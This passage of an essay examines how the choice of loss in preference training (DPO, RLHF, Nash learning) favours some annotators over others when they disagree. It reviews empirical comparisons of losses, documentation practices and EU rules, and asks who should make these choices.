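They consider the higher figures more relevant, because a low rate of violations is hardly reassuring if it only reflects how rarely a single annotator matters. The lower figures are a better guide to how often violations would occur in a dataset like CoVal. Larger datasets don't remove the problem for DPO. Only the proportions of votes matter, so a thousand newcomers who join three thousand annotators can have the same perverse effect as one who joins three. When the researchers trained three models with DPO on the relevant prompts, 65 of the 67 predicted violations appeared, so the problem is not an artefact of the formula.

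Failures of commutativity are more common and larger. At a τ of 0.01, at least 18% to 21% of all CoVal cases contain two groups of annotators for whom the order of training matters under Nash learning. In one case, reversing the order moves almost all the probability from one answer to another. Developers often train in stages, so the order in which they happen to train could decide which group prevails. Under DPO the order makes no difference, at least in the ideal solution, because each stage multiplies the probabilities by new factors.

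### Must the loss match a theory of choice?

A developer might ask for a loss that is consistent with a theory of how people choose, rather than one that is fair to annotators. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this condition excludes very few losses. Meeting it is therefore less of an advantage for DPO than it might seem from the fact that DPO's loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model.

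The paper starts from axioms about choice that are much weaker than Bradley-Terry's. Under these axioms, each answer has a utility $u$, and the chance of choosing one answer over another is $F(u(a)-u(b))$ for some rising curve $F$. The chances of the two choices can add up to less than 1, which allows for people who decline to choose. By the main theorem, any loss that always falls as the chosen answer's lead in utility grows can be connected to any such curve through a *proper* loss, which is a loss on probabilities that is lowest on average when the stated probabilities are the true ones.

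The theorem covers non-convex losses and DPO with a fixed margin, but not IPO, whose loss eventually rises again. Ge and colleagues' result about unanimity applies only to convex losses. A developer could therefore look for a non-convex loss that avoids it, but neither result shows that one exists.

The compatibility is looser than it sounds. After a 70–30 vote, the logistic loss gives a gap of 0.85 whatever the developer's theory of choice, but someone who believes that choices follow a normal curve would read that gap as an 80–20 preference. No curve in the class fits the hundred annotators either, for much the same reason that the Bradley-Terry curve doesn't. Each curve implies that because Direct beats Hedged, Direct should also do better against Refusal than Hedged does, and Direct doesn't. A theory of choice therefore gives a developer little reason to prefer one loss to another, least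 of all when people disagree.

### Answers that nobody has voted on

An election chooses from a fixed list of candidates, but a reward model has to grade answers that didn't exist when the annotators gave their preferences. Ge and colleagues call this a much more significant difference between voting theory and preference learning than the fact that models produce scores instead of rankings. A sceptic could conclude that voting axioms address the wrong problem.

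The objection is strong against claims of a guarantee. A rule that respects unanimity on the answers people compared may still violate it on a new answer. Holliday and colleagues' formulas also leave out the connections a model makes between similar texts. When they trained a single model on 154 prompts together instead of one at a time, its probabilities matched the formula less well. The voting description is therefore less exact for more realistic training.

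The objection is weaker against proofs of failure. In the sources example, generalisation caused the problem, because the model had to infer the value of sources from votes on answers that also differed in length. Hollender and Kraiczy respond by extending unanimity to new answers, so that if every annotator's preferences favour a certain change to an answer, the model must favour it too, even if nobody has voted on an example. Their result about evenly spread comparisons holds for this stronger condition.

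These proofs use fixed features, but developers usually let a reward model adjust its features during training. A large model may be flexible enough to avoid most such reversals. Developers can check this by setting aside pairs on which all annotators agree and counting how many the model gets wrong. Unanimity is rare in large groups, so Hollender and Kraiczy suggest treating written principles as the voters. If an answer is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another, a model that scores it lower has made a mistake that people with very different values can recognise.

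### Does choosing axioms avoid the value judgment?

Most axioms are easier to reject than unanimity. Majority consistency requires a model to follow 51 annotators over 49, and to switch completely to the other view if two of the 51 change their minds. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is desirable and suggest a compromise between the groups may often be better. Commutativity is attractive if all the votes are evidence about the same question, but a developer who thinks people's views have changed may want the latest votes to count for more.

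Even when a theorem singles out one rule, choosing between its conditions and others is a value judgment. The theorem behind maximal lotteries is a good reason to use Nash learning only for someone who accepts the theorem's conditions. Holliday and colleagues don't find those conditions clearly more compelling than monotonicity, which Nash learning can violate.

Axioms do make that judgment easier to discuss. People can argue about whether a narrow majority should always prevail before they know which answer that rule would favour, so they are less likely to choose a principle for its result. The 45 who wanted something other than the Direct answer also have a clearer idea of what they would have to argue against if the developer says that the chatbot follows even narrow majorities, rather than only that the model minimises a standard loss.

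## Do these choices visibly change trained models?

A disagreement about axioms matters in practice only if different losses produce noticeably different chatbots. There is a good case that the data, the size of the model and the success of the training run affect the result so much that the form of the loss hardly matters. Margins improved the accuracy of Llama 2's reward model by half a percentage point, which is consistent with this view.

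### What happens when only the loss changes?

Papers that introduce a new loss usually report that it beats DPO, but each uses its own models, data and settings. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, held these fixed and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems with DPO and 19 variants of it, five times each. DPO averaged 49.8% correct answers and the best variant, ORPO, 53.9%. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse, at 38.2%. On general reasoning tasks outside the training data, the main methods scored within half a point of one another.

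Li estimates that model size accounts for about 50 points, the general type of training about 10 and the loss about 1. The last figure is probably too low. Given the variation Li reports between DPO runs, two losses would have to differ by about 6 points to pass the significance test, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate effect. The ranking of the losses also changed with model size. In a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO came first, with 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%.

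Li used each method's published default settings. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, instead tuned eight losses separately, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. On summaries of Reddit posts, the losses performed nearly the same, with a GPT-4 judge preferring the models' summaries to reference summaries 87% to 93% of the time. On a harder mix of prompts, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the four losses that use the gap between the two answers' scores, including DPO, had win rates of 19.0% to 21.5% on the ArenaHard benchmark, while the four that separately raise the preferred answer's score and lower the other's had 13.5% to 17.3%. The two groups did not clearly differ with a 3-billion-parameter model.

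Tuning often mattered more than the choice between tuned losses. Adding a tuned β to one of the weaker losses raised its win rate on summaries by 43 points. SimPO and ORPO, which were 16 points apart in Li's small model, were less than a point apart on ArenaHard after tuning. The models and tasks differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it suggests that many reported differences between losses come from differences in settings.

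The largest comparison, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), found a similar result. It covered more than 3,500 training runs with 17 algorithms on 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. DPO, IPO and several simple reinforcement learning methods all finished near the top. But the AI judge that compared the answers was right only about 70% of the time. If its mistakes are random, a true 10-point difference in win rate shrinks to 4 points, which is close to the standard error of about 3.5 points with 200 prompts per model. The results can therefore separate good methods from bad ones but can't rank the good ones.

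### Many losses are the same loss

These results are similar partly because researchers have often derived the same loss in different ways. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, examined 33 published methods and found that 25 of them reduced to 14 forms. Many more forms are possible. Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024), in *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, calculate that there could be up to 4.3 billion variants of DPO.

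Gaikwad's algorithm starts with the difference between two answers' scores and breaks each loss down into three operations:

- adding a term for each answer, such as DPO's reference probability
- multiplying the difference by a weight
- applying a curve, such as the logistic one

The operations combine into one standard form if each added term belongs to a single answer, the weight depends only on the prompt, and the curve never changes direction. Two losses with the same form have the same ideal ranking of answers.

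Ten methods share DPO's form, including Self-Play Preference Optimization, which was derived from a game between two policies. SimPO and ORPO share another form, and IPO has a third. KTO doesn't reduce to any standard form because the weight it gives an answer depends on which side of the reference point the answer is on. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, doesn't either, because it measures each reward against the other rewards in its batch. How strongly it favours one answer over another therefore depends on what else the model wrote. For example, two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 are 2 units apart if they are alone in the batch, but only about 0.9 apart if the batch also contains two worse answers.

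Choosing between two fully equivalent losses involves no value judgment. But Gaikwad's equivalence covers only the ideal solution, not the path training takes to reach it, so SimPO and ORPO could share a form and still finish at opposite ends of Li's ranking. It also assumes that one score per answer can represent people's preferences. Gaikwad puts Nash-MD, an algorithm for Nash learning, in the same class as DPO. Among the hundred annotators, however, DPO favours Hedged and Nash learning favours Direct, so the two are not equivalent when people disagree in this way.

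### Is the Bradley-Terry model needed at all?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that the Bradley-Terry model isn't necessary. If a developer uses a reward model only to pick the best of several answers, the scores need to put the answers in the right order, but the gaps between scores don't matter. They call this property order consistency. As an alternative, they train an ordinary classifier to predict from a single answer whether it won its comparison, and use the classifier's log-odds as the score.

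The researchers compared Bradley-Terry reward models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. An existing reward model labeled the data in place of annotators, and the researchers added errors to its labels. Each new reward model then picked the best of 500 answers, and the labeling model graded the choice. The classifiers generally did better, especially when many labels were wrong, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% were wrong. Training on comparisons between answers to different prompts also produced much better reward models when the answers to any one prompt were too alike to be informative.

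Hedged would still score highest among the hundred annotators if this classifier replaced Bradley-Terry. With enough data, the classifier learns each answer's Borda score. In log-odds, Hedged then leads Direct by 0.77, compared with 0.53 under Bradley-Terry. With a β of 0.5 and an even reference policy, the larger gap raises the odds of Hedged over Direct from 2.9 to 4.7. Sun and colleagues show that developers can do without the Bradley-Terry formula, but their replacement still follows the Borda rule. Their simulated annotators also shared a single set of true scores, so every disagreement in the experiment was an error.

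### Does successful training matter more than the objective?

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, begin with the question of how to evaluate a model using nothing but preferences. They set two conditions. For a single prompt and a single pair of answers, the evaluation must rise with the chance that people prefer the model's answer. For a mixture of prompts, answers or opponents, it must be the average over the mixture. They prove that only a form of win rate meets both conditions:

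$$W_h(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_0}\Big[h\big(p(y,y')\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the opponent, $p(y,y')$ is the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$, and $h$ is any increasing function. If $h(p) = p$, the formula gives the ordinary win rate. If $h$ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model is correct, maximising the formula is the same as maximising average reward, as RLHF does.

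RLHF and Nash learning both optimise some version of win rate (with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy), but DPO doesn't, because its loss can fall while probability moves to bad answers that nobody compared. Zhang and Ranganath therefore advise developers to use win rate instead of the loss to decide when to stop DPO training. Imitating only the preferred answers is weaker still, since they prove that it raises the win rate over the starting model by at most a fixed amount, which is small if the starting model's answers are all about equally popular.

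The experiments didn't support this theory's ranking of RLHF above DPO and DPO above imitation. Zhang and Ranganath trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in 72 settings, combining two datasets, three choices of $h$, four values of β and three ways of estimating people's preferences. On the Anthropic data, win rates over the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%, so some runs made the model much worse. No choice of $h$ did consistently better than the others. Even giving the algorithm the exact preferences it would be graded on didn't reliably help. The best predictor of win rate was how far training had improved its own objective (p < 0.0001). Neither β nor the method of estimating preferences correlated significantly with win rate.

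This is good evidence that developers should worry about failed training runs before they worry about $h$. It is weaker evidence that the objective doesn't matter, because training failures that move the win rate by 30 points can hide smaller effects. As training becomes more reliable, the trained model should come closer to the objective's optimum. The experiment also used a single judge model for both the labels and the grades, so it didn't include groups of people who wanted different things. Zhang and Ranganath prove that if the Bradley-Terry model is correct, every $h$ leads to the same best policy against every opponent. The choice of $h$ can change the best policy only when preferences don't fit that model, as with the hundred annotators.

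### What average win rate hides

For the hundred annotators, the win rate depends on how often the opponent refuses, just as the Borda ranking depends on the share of refusals in the pool. The function $h$ can also change which response comes first. If the opponent refuses 8% of the time and otherwise answers directly, Direct has a higher ordinary win rate than Hedged, 50.4% to 49.4%. If $h$ instead squares each vote share, a choice that also satisfies Zhang and Ranganath's conditions, Hedged comes first.

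Even when everyone agrees on the opponent and on $h$, an average win rate doesn't show which users gain. A 60% win rate could mean that every user prefers the new model's answers on 60% of prompts, or that 60% of users always prefer its answers and the other 40% never do. The new model is modestly better for everyone in the first case, but worse for 40% of users on every prompt in the second.

Benchmarks also dilute the prompts on which people disagree. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's prompts are like the one about frankness, and that two models trained with different losses answer the rest identically. On the contested prompts, one model answers directly and the other hedges, so everyone who asks one of those questions gets a different answer depending on the loss. If the direct answer wins 55% of those comparisons, the first model's overall win rate is 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 55%, or 50.25%.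 That looks like a tie, and a benchmark would need about 160,000 comparisons for the difference from 50% to reach twice its standard error.

Such an effect was very unlikely to show up in the controlled comparisons. Li's main test was mathematics, where nobody prefers the wrong answer. The other comparisons relied on an AI judge, which applies a single standard, while real users have conflicting ones.

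### What experiments on disagreement have found

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, deliberately chose material on which people disagree. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender, producing 27,375 ratings on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Raters of the same answer gave different scores in 85% of cases, though some differences were as small as "agree" versus "strongly agree".

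Ali and colleagues then trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on equal amounts of data from different groups. Models trained on liberal and conservative participants' ratings differed by 5.0 percentage points in emotional awareness, and those trained on white and Black participants' ratings differed by 4.7. For toxicity, models trained on women's and men's ratings differed by 3.4 points. These gaps are modest, partly because members of the same group disagreed a good deal with one another.

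How the researchers combined the ratings had a larger effect. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's rating of each answer. Some of this advantage may come from having more data, since each answer had about three ratings. A five-point scale reduced toxicity about 22% more than a yes-or-no rating, and DPO reduced it about eight times as much as GRPO. These technical choices made a substantial difference to toxicity, but the results don't measure whether the people whom a majority vote would have overruled were happier with the answers.

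The earlier experiments on the three-colour majority cycle and on the CoVal rankings tested the predictions about voting more directly. They show that the differences can persist after training, but the colour experiment used simulated votes, and the CoVal experiment used prompts that the researchers selected because their formula predicted a violation.

The choice among well-tuned losses probably has little to do with values for mathematics, code and other questions with a checkable answer. The evidence for this is fairly strong for models of up to 14 billion parameters. The same is likely true for ordinary requests, such as summaries, on which most people roughly agree.

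The loss is most likely to matter when people disagree consistently and the possible answers include both a divisive favourite and a widely acceptable compromise. Plausible examples are prompts about political questions, how frankly to describe medical risks, and how offensive a joke can be. The theorems are strong evidence that different losses favour different answers to such prompts, but the evidence about how often this happens in deployed chatbots is weak. A better test, which none of the experiments above ran, would be to train two copies of the same model on votes from groups known to disagree, using a different loss for each copy, and then ask each group to rate the results.

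## Which choices need an explicit justification?

A training run involves hundreds of settings, too many for readers to go through a defence of each one. A developer needs to explain the choices that are value judgments. A choice is a value judgment if reasonable options give different results, the difference helps some people and hurts others, and evidence doesn't settle which option to use. The table applies this test to the main choices, for prompts on which annotators disagree.

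| Choice | What it favours | Who can lose | Could evidence settle it? | Justification needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or normal curve | Nearly the same answers either way | Hardly anyone | Mostly, by checking the fit to people's choices | Little |
| One score per answer, fitted to all votes | Widely acceptable answers | People whose favourite divides opinion | No | Full |
| Pairs or whole rankings | Plackett-Luce favours compromises if fitted from the top down, and penalises them if fitted from the bottom up | People who want the compromise, or who don't | Partly, by checking the fit | Some |
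| Fixed margin | The larger side, by a wider gap | The smaller side | Partly, by testing whether the model becomes more robust | Some |
| Margin based on strength | People who feel strongly, or exaggerate | People who report mild preferences | No | Full |
| Ties | Dropping them favours the larger side among people with a preference; halving them favours the starting model | The smaller side if ties are dropped, the larger side if they are halved | Partly, by asking what each tie meant | Full if ties are common |
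| Reference policy | The habits of whoever wrote its training text | People whose views are rare in that text | Partly, by testing the quality of the writing | Full |
| β | The starting model if high, the top-scoring answer if low | People who dislike whichever of these prevails | Partly | Full |
| Annotator weights | Prolific annotators, the largest group of annotators or the largest group of users, depending on the rule | Anyone whose votes count for less | No, though surveys can supply group sizes | Full |
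| Numerical precision | Cheaper training | Usually nobody | Yes, by training both versions | Little |
| Random seed, chosen blindly | Nobody in particular | Nobody predictable | No | Little |

These ratings depend on the data. If a model learns only from problems with checkable answers, every row needs little justification.

Evidence can settle part of the choice of β because β combines two quantities. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) writes it as λ/s, where λ is the strength of the pull towards the reference policy and s is the amount of noise in people's choices. Noisier annotators need a larger real difference between two answers to reach the same 73% majority, so the model should move further and β should be lower. A developer can learn about the noise by having the same people repeat comparisons, but this can't show how strong the pull towards the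 reference policy should be.

The choices also interact, so it makes more sense to justify their combined result than each setting alone. In the earlier example where 30 people preferred A, 10 preferred B and 60 saw no difference, dropping the ties instead of splitting them evenly multiplies the odds for A by 4 at a β of 0.5, but by about 1,000 at a β of 0.1. A tie rule that has a mild effect at one β can therefore leave the minority's preferred answer with almost no probability at another.

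### What 94 papers left out

Researchers seldom explain even the basic terms. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started from four papers on training with human feedback, each with more than 1,000 citations. They found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these four, sorted them by number of citations, and kept 94 after discarding those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two team members read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defined values, whose values it meant and whether it gave the number of human raters.

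Of the papers, 79% didn't define or describe values, and 82% used preferences in place of values. Only 9% based values on principles, and 91% didn't identify a particular group whose values the model should follow. Among papers that used human raters, 77% didn't report how many.

That last figure is doubtful because Smart and colleagues also write that 29 of the 94 papers gave a number of raters. Even if all 94 had used human raters, 23% would be only about 22. The readers also agreed on this question only 64% of the time, with a kappa of 0.06 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). They agreed more often about whether a paper defined values (75%, with a kappa of 0.22) and whether it relied on preferences (86%, with a kappa of 0.47).

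The team's choice of papers also affects the results, because all four starting papers are about learning from preferences and the papers that cite them were likely to rely on preferences too. The sample is small, ends in 2024 and includes only research papers, not companies' records of their products. It is good evidence that influential researchers often left their values unstated, but it doesn't show how often developers leave a choice of loss unexplained.

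Two examples in the sample show the difference an explanation makes. In a 2018 paper, Leike and colleagues called their approach agnostic about ethics, given enough feedback. The hundred annotators who ranked Direct, Hedged and Refusal are a counterexample, because even with unlimited feedback, training on all the votes favours Hedged, while training on majority verdicts favours Direct. OpenAI's InstructGPT team was more candid and acknowledged that its method fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mainly its own labellers and researchers.

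### What should a justification contain?

Stanford's course on preference learning offers a template with six entries: the decision, the value it prioritises, the value it sacrifices, who benefits, who is harmed, and what the developer will do to limit the harm. In its example, a developer uses DPO with a reference policy that gives prolific annotators more weight. This prioritises statistical efficiency over equal influence, and the developer limits the harm by setting a minimum quota of data from each group.

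Here is the same template filled in for a developer who drops ties in the example of the 30, the 10 and the 60. It assumes that the 60 found both answers equally good, that β is 0.5, and that the alternative is to halve the ties.

| Entry | Dropping ties between equally good answers |
|---|---|
| Decision | Train only on the 40 votes that express a preference |
| Value prioritised | The people who care about a choice should decide it |
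| Value sacrificed | Caution about changing a model when most people see no difference |
| Who benefits | The 30 who prefer A, which the model gives 90% of the time instead of 69% |
| Who is harmed | The 10 who prefer B, which the model gives 10% of the time instead of 31% |
| Mitigation | Label "both bad" and "can't tell" separately, and halve the ties when fewer than 5% of annotators have a preference |

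The template needs three additions. It should include the alternative, because nobody can tell who benefits from a choice without comparing it to another. It should also give the reason for accepting the trade-off it records, which here would be that the 60 lose nothing whichever answer the model gives. Finally, the developer should state what would change the decision, such as a follow-up survey in which many of the 60 admit that they couldn't judge the answers.

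Other proposals cover more of the system. Developers already use datasheets to describe training data and model cards to describe finished models. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposes a third document, the reward report, to describe what a system optimises. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) divides the report into six sections: basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people and institutions it affects, technical implementation, evaluation, and maintenance.

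Several of their questions apply directly to preference losses. They ask how the developer scaled the different terms of a loss, which would cover β, and whether the developer reweighted, filtered or discarded data, which would cover annotator weights and dropped ties. They also ask which other algorithms the developer tried and whether users can contest the system's decisions. None of their questions covers how the loss treats disagreement between annotators, so a developer would have to add one.

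Gilbert and colleagues wrote an example report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve using feedback from its users. The report includes questions about which outputs would make Meta take the chatbot offline and who could veto its public operation. A description of a loss function would not normally cover these questions, but they matter to people harmed by the resulting system.

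### What does European law require?

Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made" and what they designed the model to optimise for. Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe, where applicable, how they adapted the model through alignment and fine-tuning. The annex doesn't mention preference losses, but its wording seems broad enough to cover them.

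A short answer may satisfy this requirement, however. The GPAI Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form*, which providers can use to meet these duties, recommends 400 words on the training process and 200 on the reasons for key choices. Its sample answer names the loss and the optimisation algorithm for the first stage of training. For the later stage, it says only that the developer trained the model on human preferences for 10 epochs (passes through the data) to align it with human values. A provider who followed this example could leave out every choice in the first table.

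Few people see these documents. The EU's AI Office can request them under the GPAI Code of Practice's *Transparency Chapter*, for itself or for national authorities, and must keep them confidential. Businesses that build on the model don't receive the entries on training design and its rationale, and the code only encourages providers to consider publishing them. Providers must keep earlier versions for ten years after a model's release, so an investigator could at least reconstruct a decision. Many open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The public gets a different document, such as OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes the types and quantities of training data.

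Two other European requirements come closer to a discussion of values. The Act's separate list for high-risk AI systems, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires information about the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. It also covers trade-offs, but only those involved in meeting the Act's requirements. Under the code of practice, companies commit to describing how a model should behave and how it should prioritise conflicting principles. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* argues that this description must cover all intended behaviour that significantly affects systemic risk. That probably wouldn't include how frankly a chatbot explains a drug's side effects.

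Recent reports on leading models describe their training in general terms. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says later training aims for behaviour that fits the values in Claude's constitution. It also says crowd workers help through "preference selection", but these passages don't specify the loss or how the company combines the workers' choices. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 describes the sources of training data and the use of reinforcement learning to teach reasoning. OpenAI partly credits changes in grading during reinforcement learning for GPT-6 Astra's better alignment. The developers of the open model Apertus 1.5, however, published their β, so outsiders can estimate how much weight the starting model has in training.

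### Does the value judgment belong in the loss?

A developer could train a model only to predict people's judgments, then apply the value judgment through a rule that is easier to inspect and change. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, works out when this is better.

Suppose a filter estimates the probability that an answer is unacceptable, and its developer assigns a penalty of 3 to showing an unacceptable answer and 2 to blocking an acceptable one. The filter should then block an answer when the probability exceeds 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. The developer can weight the two kinds of error by these penalties during training, or train without weights and set the threshold at 40% afterwards. With perfect learning, both methods block the same answers.

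Because data are limited, developers usually penalise extreme predictions to prevent overfitting. Gans proves that, under certain conditions, weighting the loss by the costs of errors then reduces the incentive to tell cases apart and pulls the estimates towards the average. Suppose training without weights gives half the answers a probability of 10% and the other half 50%. The filter blocks the second half, and the average cost is 0.65. If training with weights narrows the estimates to 25% and 35%, the filter blocks nothing, and the average cost rises to 0.90.

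The theorem doesn't cover every weighted loss. Its main condition holds for the usual one only if neither weight exceeds 1. With larger weights, putting the costs into the loss could even make the predictions more informative.

The argument also assumes that people use the predictions well. Gans cites a study of radiologists who received well-calibrated probabilities from an AI system and often overrode confident predictions with their own less accurate judgments. If probabilities take too much effort to use, it can be better to build the decision into training. A simpler display, such as a few levels of risk, might solve this problem without discarding information.

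RLHF puts the value judgment into the model that writes the answers. This improves results when the reward matches what people want and the goal is stable, but it makes the goal harder to change later. Suppose the starting model gives Direct, Hedged and Refusal equally often, and a company trains it on the hundred annotators' votes. A year later, the company decides to follow the majority and show Direct whenever it appears among ten sampled answers. Ten answers from the starting model would include at least one Direct 98% of the time. After training, the figure is 5% with a β of 0.1 and 94% with a β of 0.5, because a higher β keeps the model closer to the starting model. Gans recommends keeping it closer when goals may change or the reward may be wrong. The drawback of choosing among samples is that the company must generate ten answers for every one it shows.

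A later rule can use only the information the earlier model kept. The Bradley-Terry scores rank Hedged above Direct, so a rule that uses only those scores cannot identify Direct as the majority winner. To postpone the decision, the developer needs either a model that keeps the vote share for each pair or several reward models that represent different views.

A developer must decide before training whom to ask, which answers to compare and what counts as a tie, because these choices determine what the model records. The developer can often decide later how to combine the preferences of groups that disagree and how much harm to any one group is acceptable. These choices suit a rule separate from the model, because people disagree about them and may change their minds. The rule still needs a justification, but critics can examine it without understanding the training code, and the developer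 can change it without retraining the model.

### Cost, secrecy and empty paperwork

Documenting the choice of loss takes time, especially for a small team, but the developer can limit the work by fitting two reward models to the same comparisons with different losses and counting the prompts on which the top answer changes. If these prompts are few and low-stakes, one line in the training record is enough. If the changes affect medical or political answers, writing a page of explanation takes little work compared with training and deploying the model.

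Trade secrecy is a better reason to withhold some details than to withhold the whole explanation. A company may reasonably hide its data mixture or the exact design of its graders, since these took money to develop and rivals could copy them. But a competitor gains very little from learning that a company counts each person equally rather than each label. Researchers have published the standard losses, and Meta published the margins it used for Llama 2. The EU's confidential disclosure protects secrets, but it also keeps the reasons for a choice from the people whom the choice disadvantages. A company could say publicly whom its choice favours and why, and give regulators the exact settings in private.

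The objection that documentation may change nothing is harder to answer. A developer can choose a loss for convenience and write a principled reason for it afterwards. Stanford's course lists this kind of rationalisation among its warning signs. Gilbert and colleagues illustrate their format with four systems but don't test whether filling it in changes anyone's decisions.

The design includes a partial remedy. Each report has a changelog and a list of "update triggers", events that oblige the developer to revisit it. Examples include a performance measure crossing a set threshold and a demand for an audit by a group with the power to make one. A developer can go further by writing the justification before seeing which answers win, so that whoever approves the choice can compare the stated reason with the result. For the tie rule, the developer could commit in advance to bringing in expert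 annotators if more than a fifth of the ties turn out to mean "can't tell". Outsiders could then check whether the developer did so.

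## Who should make these choices?

A published justification lets outsiders check a developer's reasons, but the developer still makes the decision. In practice, the decision often falls to an engineer, who may have kept the software's default loss without noticing that it favors some values over others. An and Du write that many machine learning systems already apply voting rules "without explicit normative scrutiny".

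### Five candidates

The case for engineers is that they understand what each setting does and how the settings interact, and can correct a failing training run faster than any committee could. But while they can use this expertise to predict what a loss will do to the 45 annotators who dislike the Direct answer, they can't use it to determine how much those annotators' objections should count.

Company leaders have the authority to decide, and boards, courts and journalists can hold them to account. They also have information that annotators lack. In the exercise described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), internal reviewers considered whether more permissive rules could enable mass manipulation, which nobody can see by comparing single answers. However, leaders also answer to investors. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that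 even developers with a public-spirited mission face market incentives because they need to raise capital.

Annotators and users have a claim to a say because the answers affect them, and the people most affected by a harm often know most about it. But paying someone to compare answers doesn't make them a representative. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists online labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork among the usual sources of annotators. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, says the result reflects whichever preferences happened to be sampled within the annotation budget. A company's users are a better guide to what users want, but a chatbot's answers can also affect people who never use it.

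A representative sample of the public would include those people and give everyone in it an equal say. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people study a question and make recommendations. Alternatively, the people affected could elect representatives.

Regulators are the only candidates who can force a company to comply. They can also apply the same rule to all companies, so that no company loses customers by protecting a minority. But laws change slowly, and a government that decides how chatbots weigh political opinions could favour its own supporters.

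### Does the public have a right to a say?

The democratic argument for involving people outside the company has three premises:

1. The choice of loss distributes benefits and burdens among people who reasonably disagree.
2. A choice of this kind needs a justification that those people could accept.
3. Developers cannot supply that justification alone.

The first premise holds for the frankness example but not for arithmetic. "Reasonably" also matters, because a developer owes less to annotators who enjoy insulting answers than to those who want fewer medical warnings. The stakes matter too. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whose *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) is a standard reference on the subject, thinks legitimacy may not be a concern for less powerful AI, but that systems operating nationally or internationally may need public endorsement.

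Gabriel also makes the best-known case for the second premise. Following the philosopher John Rawls, he starts from the fact that reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about value. Even someone who had found the true moral theory probably couldn't persuade everyone else by evidence and argument. Building that theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it, which could become a form of domination. He concludes that the task is to find principles that people with different values can regard as fair.

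Rawls developed these ideas for states, not companies. A newspaper chooses its editorial line without a vote, and readers who dislike it can buy another paper. Conitzer and colleagues similarly argue that friends who can't agree on a restaurant should sometimes split up instead of forcing a minority to eat somewhere it dislikes.

The strength of this objection depends on whether people can switch to a system that behaves differently. If rival companies all use the standard loss, their chatbots will all tend to favour compromises on divisive questions, and the 55 who want the Direct answer will gain little by switching. People also cannot switch when a government adopts one system for all its citizens. The second premise is therefore strong for public services and for defaults that a whole industry shares, but weak for a specialised chatbot with many competitors.

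It is also unclear what people "could accept". One of the three approaches Gabriel considers is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people endorse the same principles for different reasons, as many do with human rights. Such principles rule out serious abuses but give no basis for choosing between Direct and Hedged. Agreement on them can also hide disagreement about what they mean. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but that interpretations of those principles differed substantially.

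Another approach is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position or moral beliefs. The veil stops people from choosing a principle because it suits them, but it doesn't settle which principle to choose. In the earlier case, the 55 need information that the Hedged answer hides and the 45 hardly care. Harsanyi, who used a similar thought experiment to defend maximising average welfare, would choose Direct. Someone who followed Rawls in giving priority to the worst-off would choose Hedged.

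The remaining approach is to combine people's views through voting and discussion. This bears on the third premise because Gabriel distinguishes between a good justification for a principle and people's actual endorsement of it. A developer can supply a justification, such as "nobody ranks the Hedged answer last", which the 55 could accept. But a developer can't endorse a principle on other people's behalf, so the third premise is true of legitimacy but not of justification in general.

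Endorsement doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Position* notes that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms, and *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that majority preference can conflict with individual liberty and the protection of minorities. The democratic argument therefore supports giving the public a say within limits that protect basic rights. It doesn't require the public to vote on every training run or to choose the formula.

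### What have developers asked the public?

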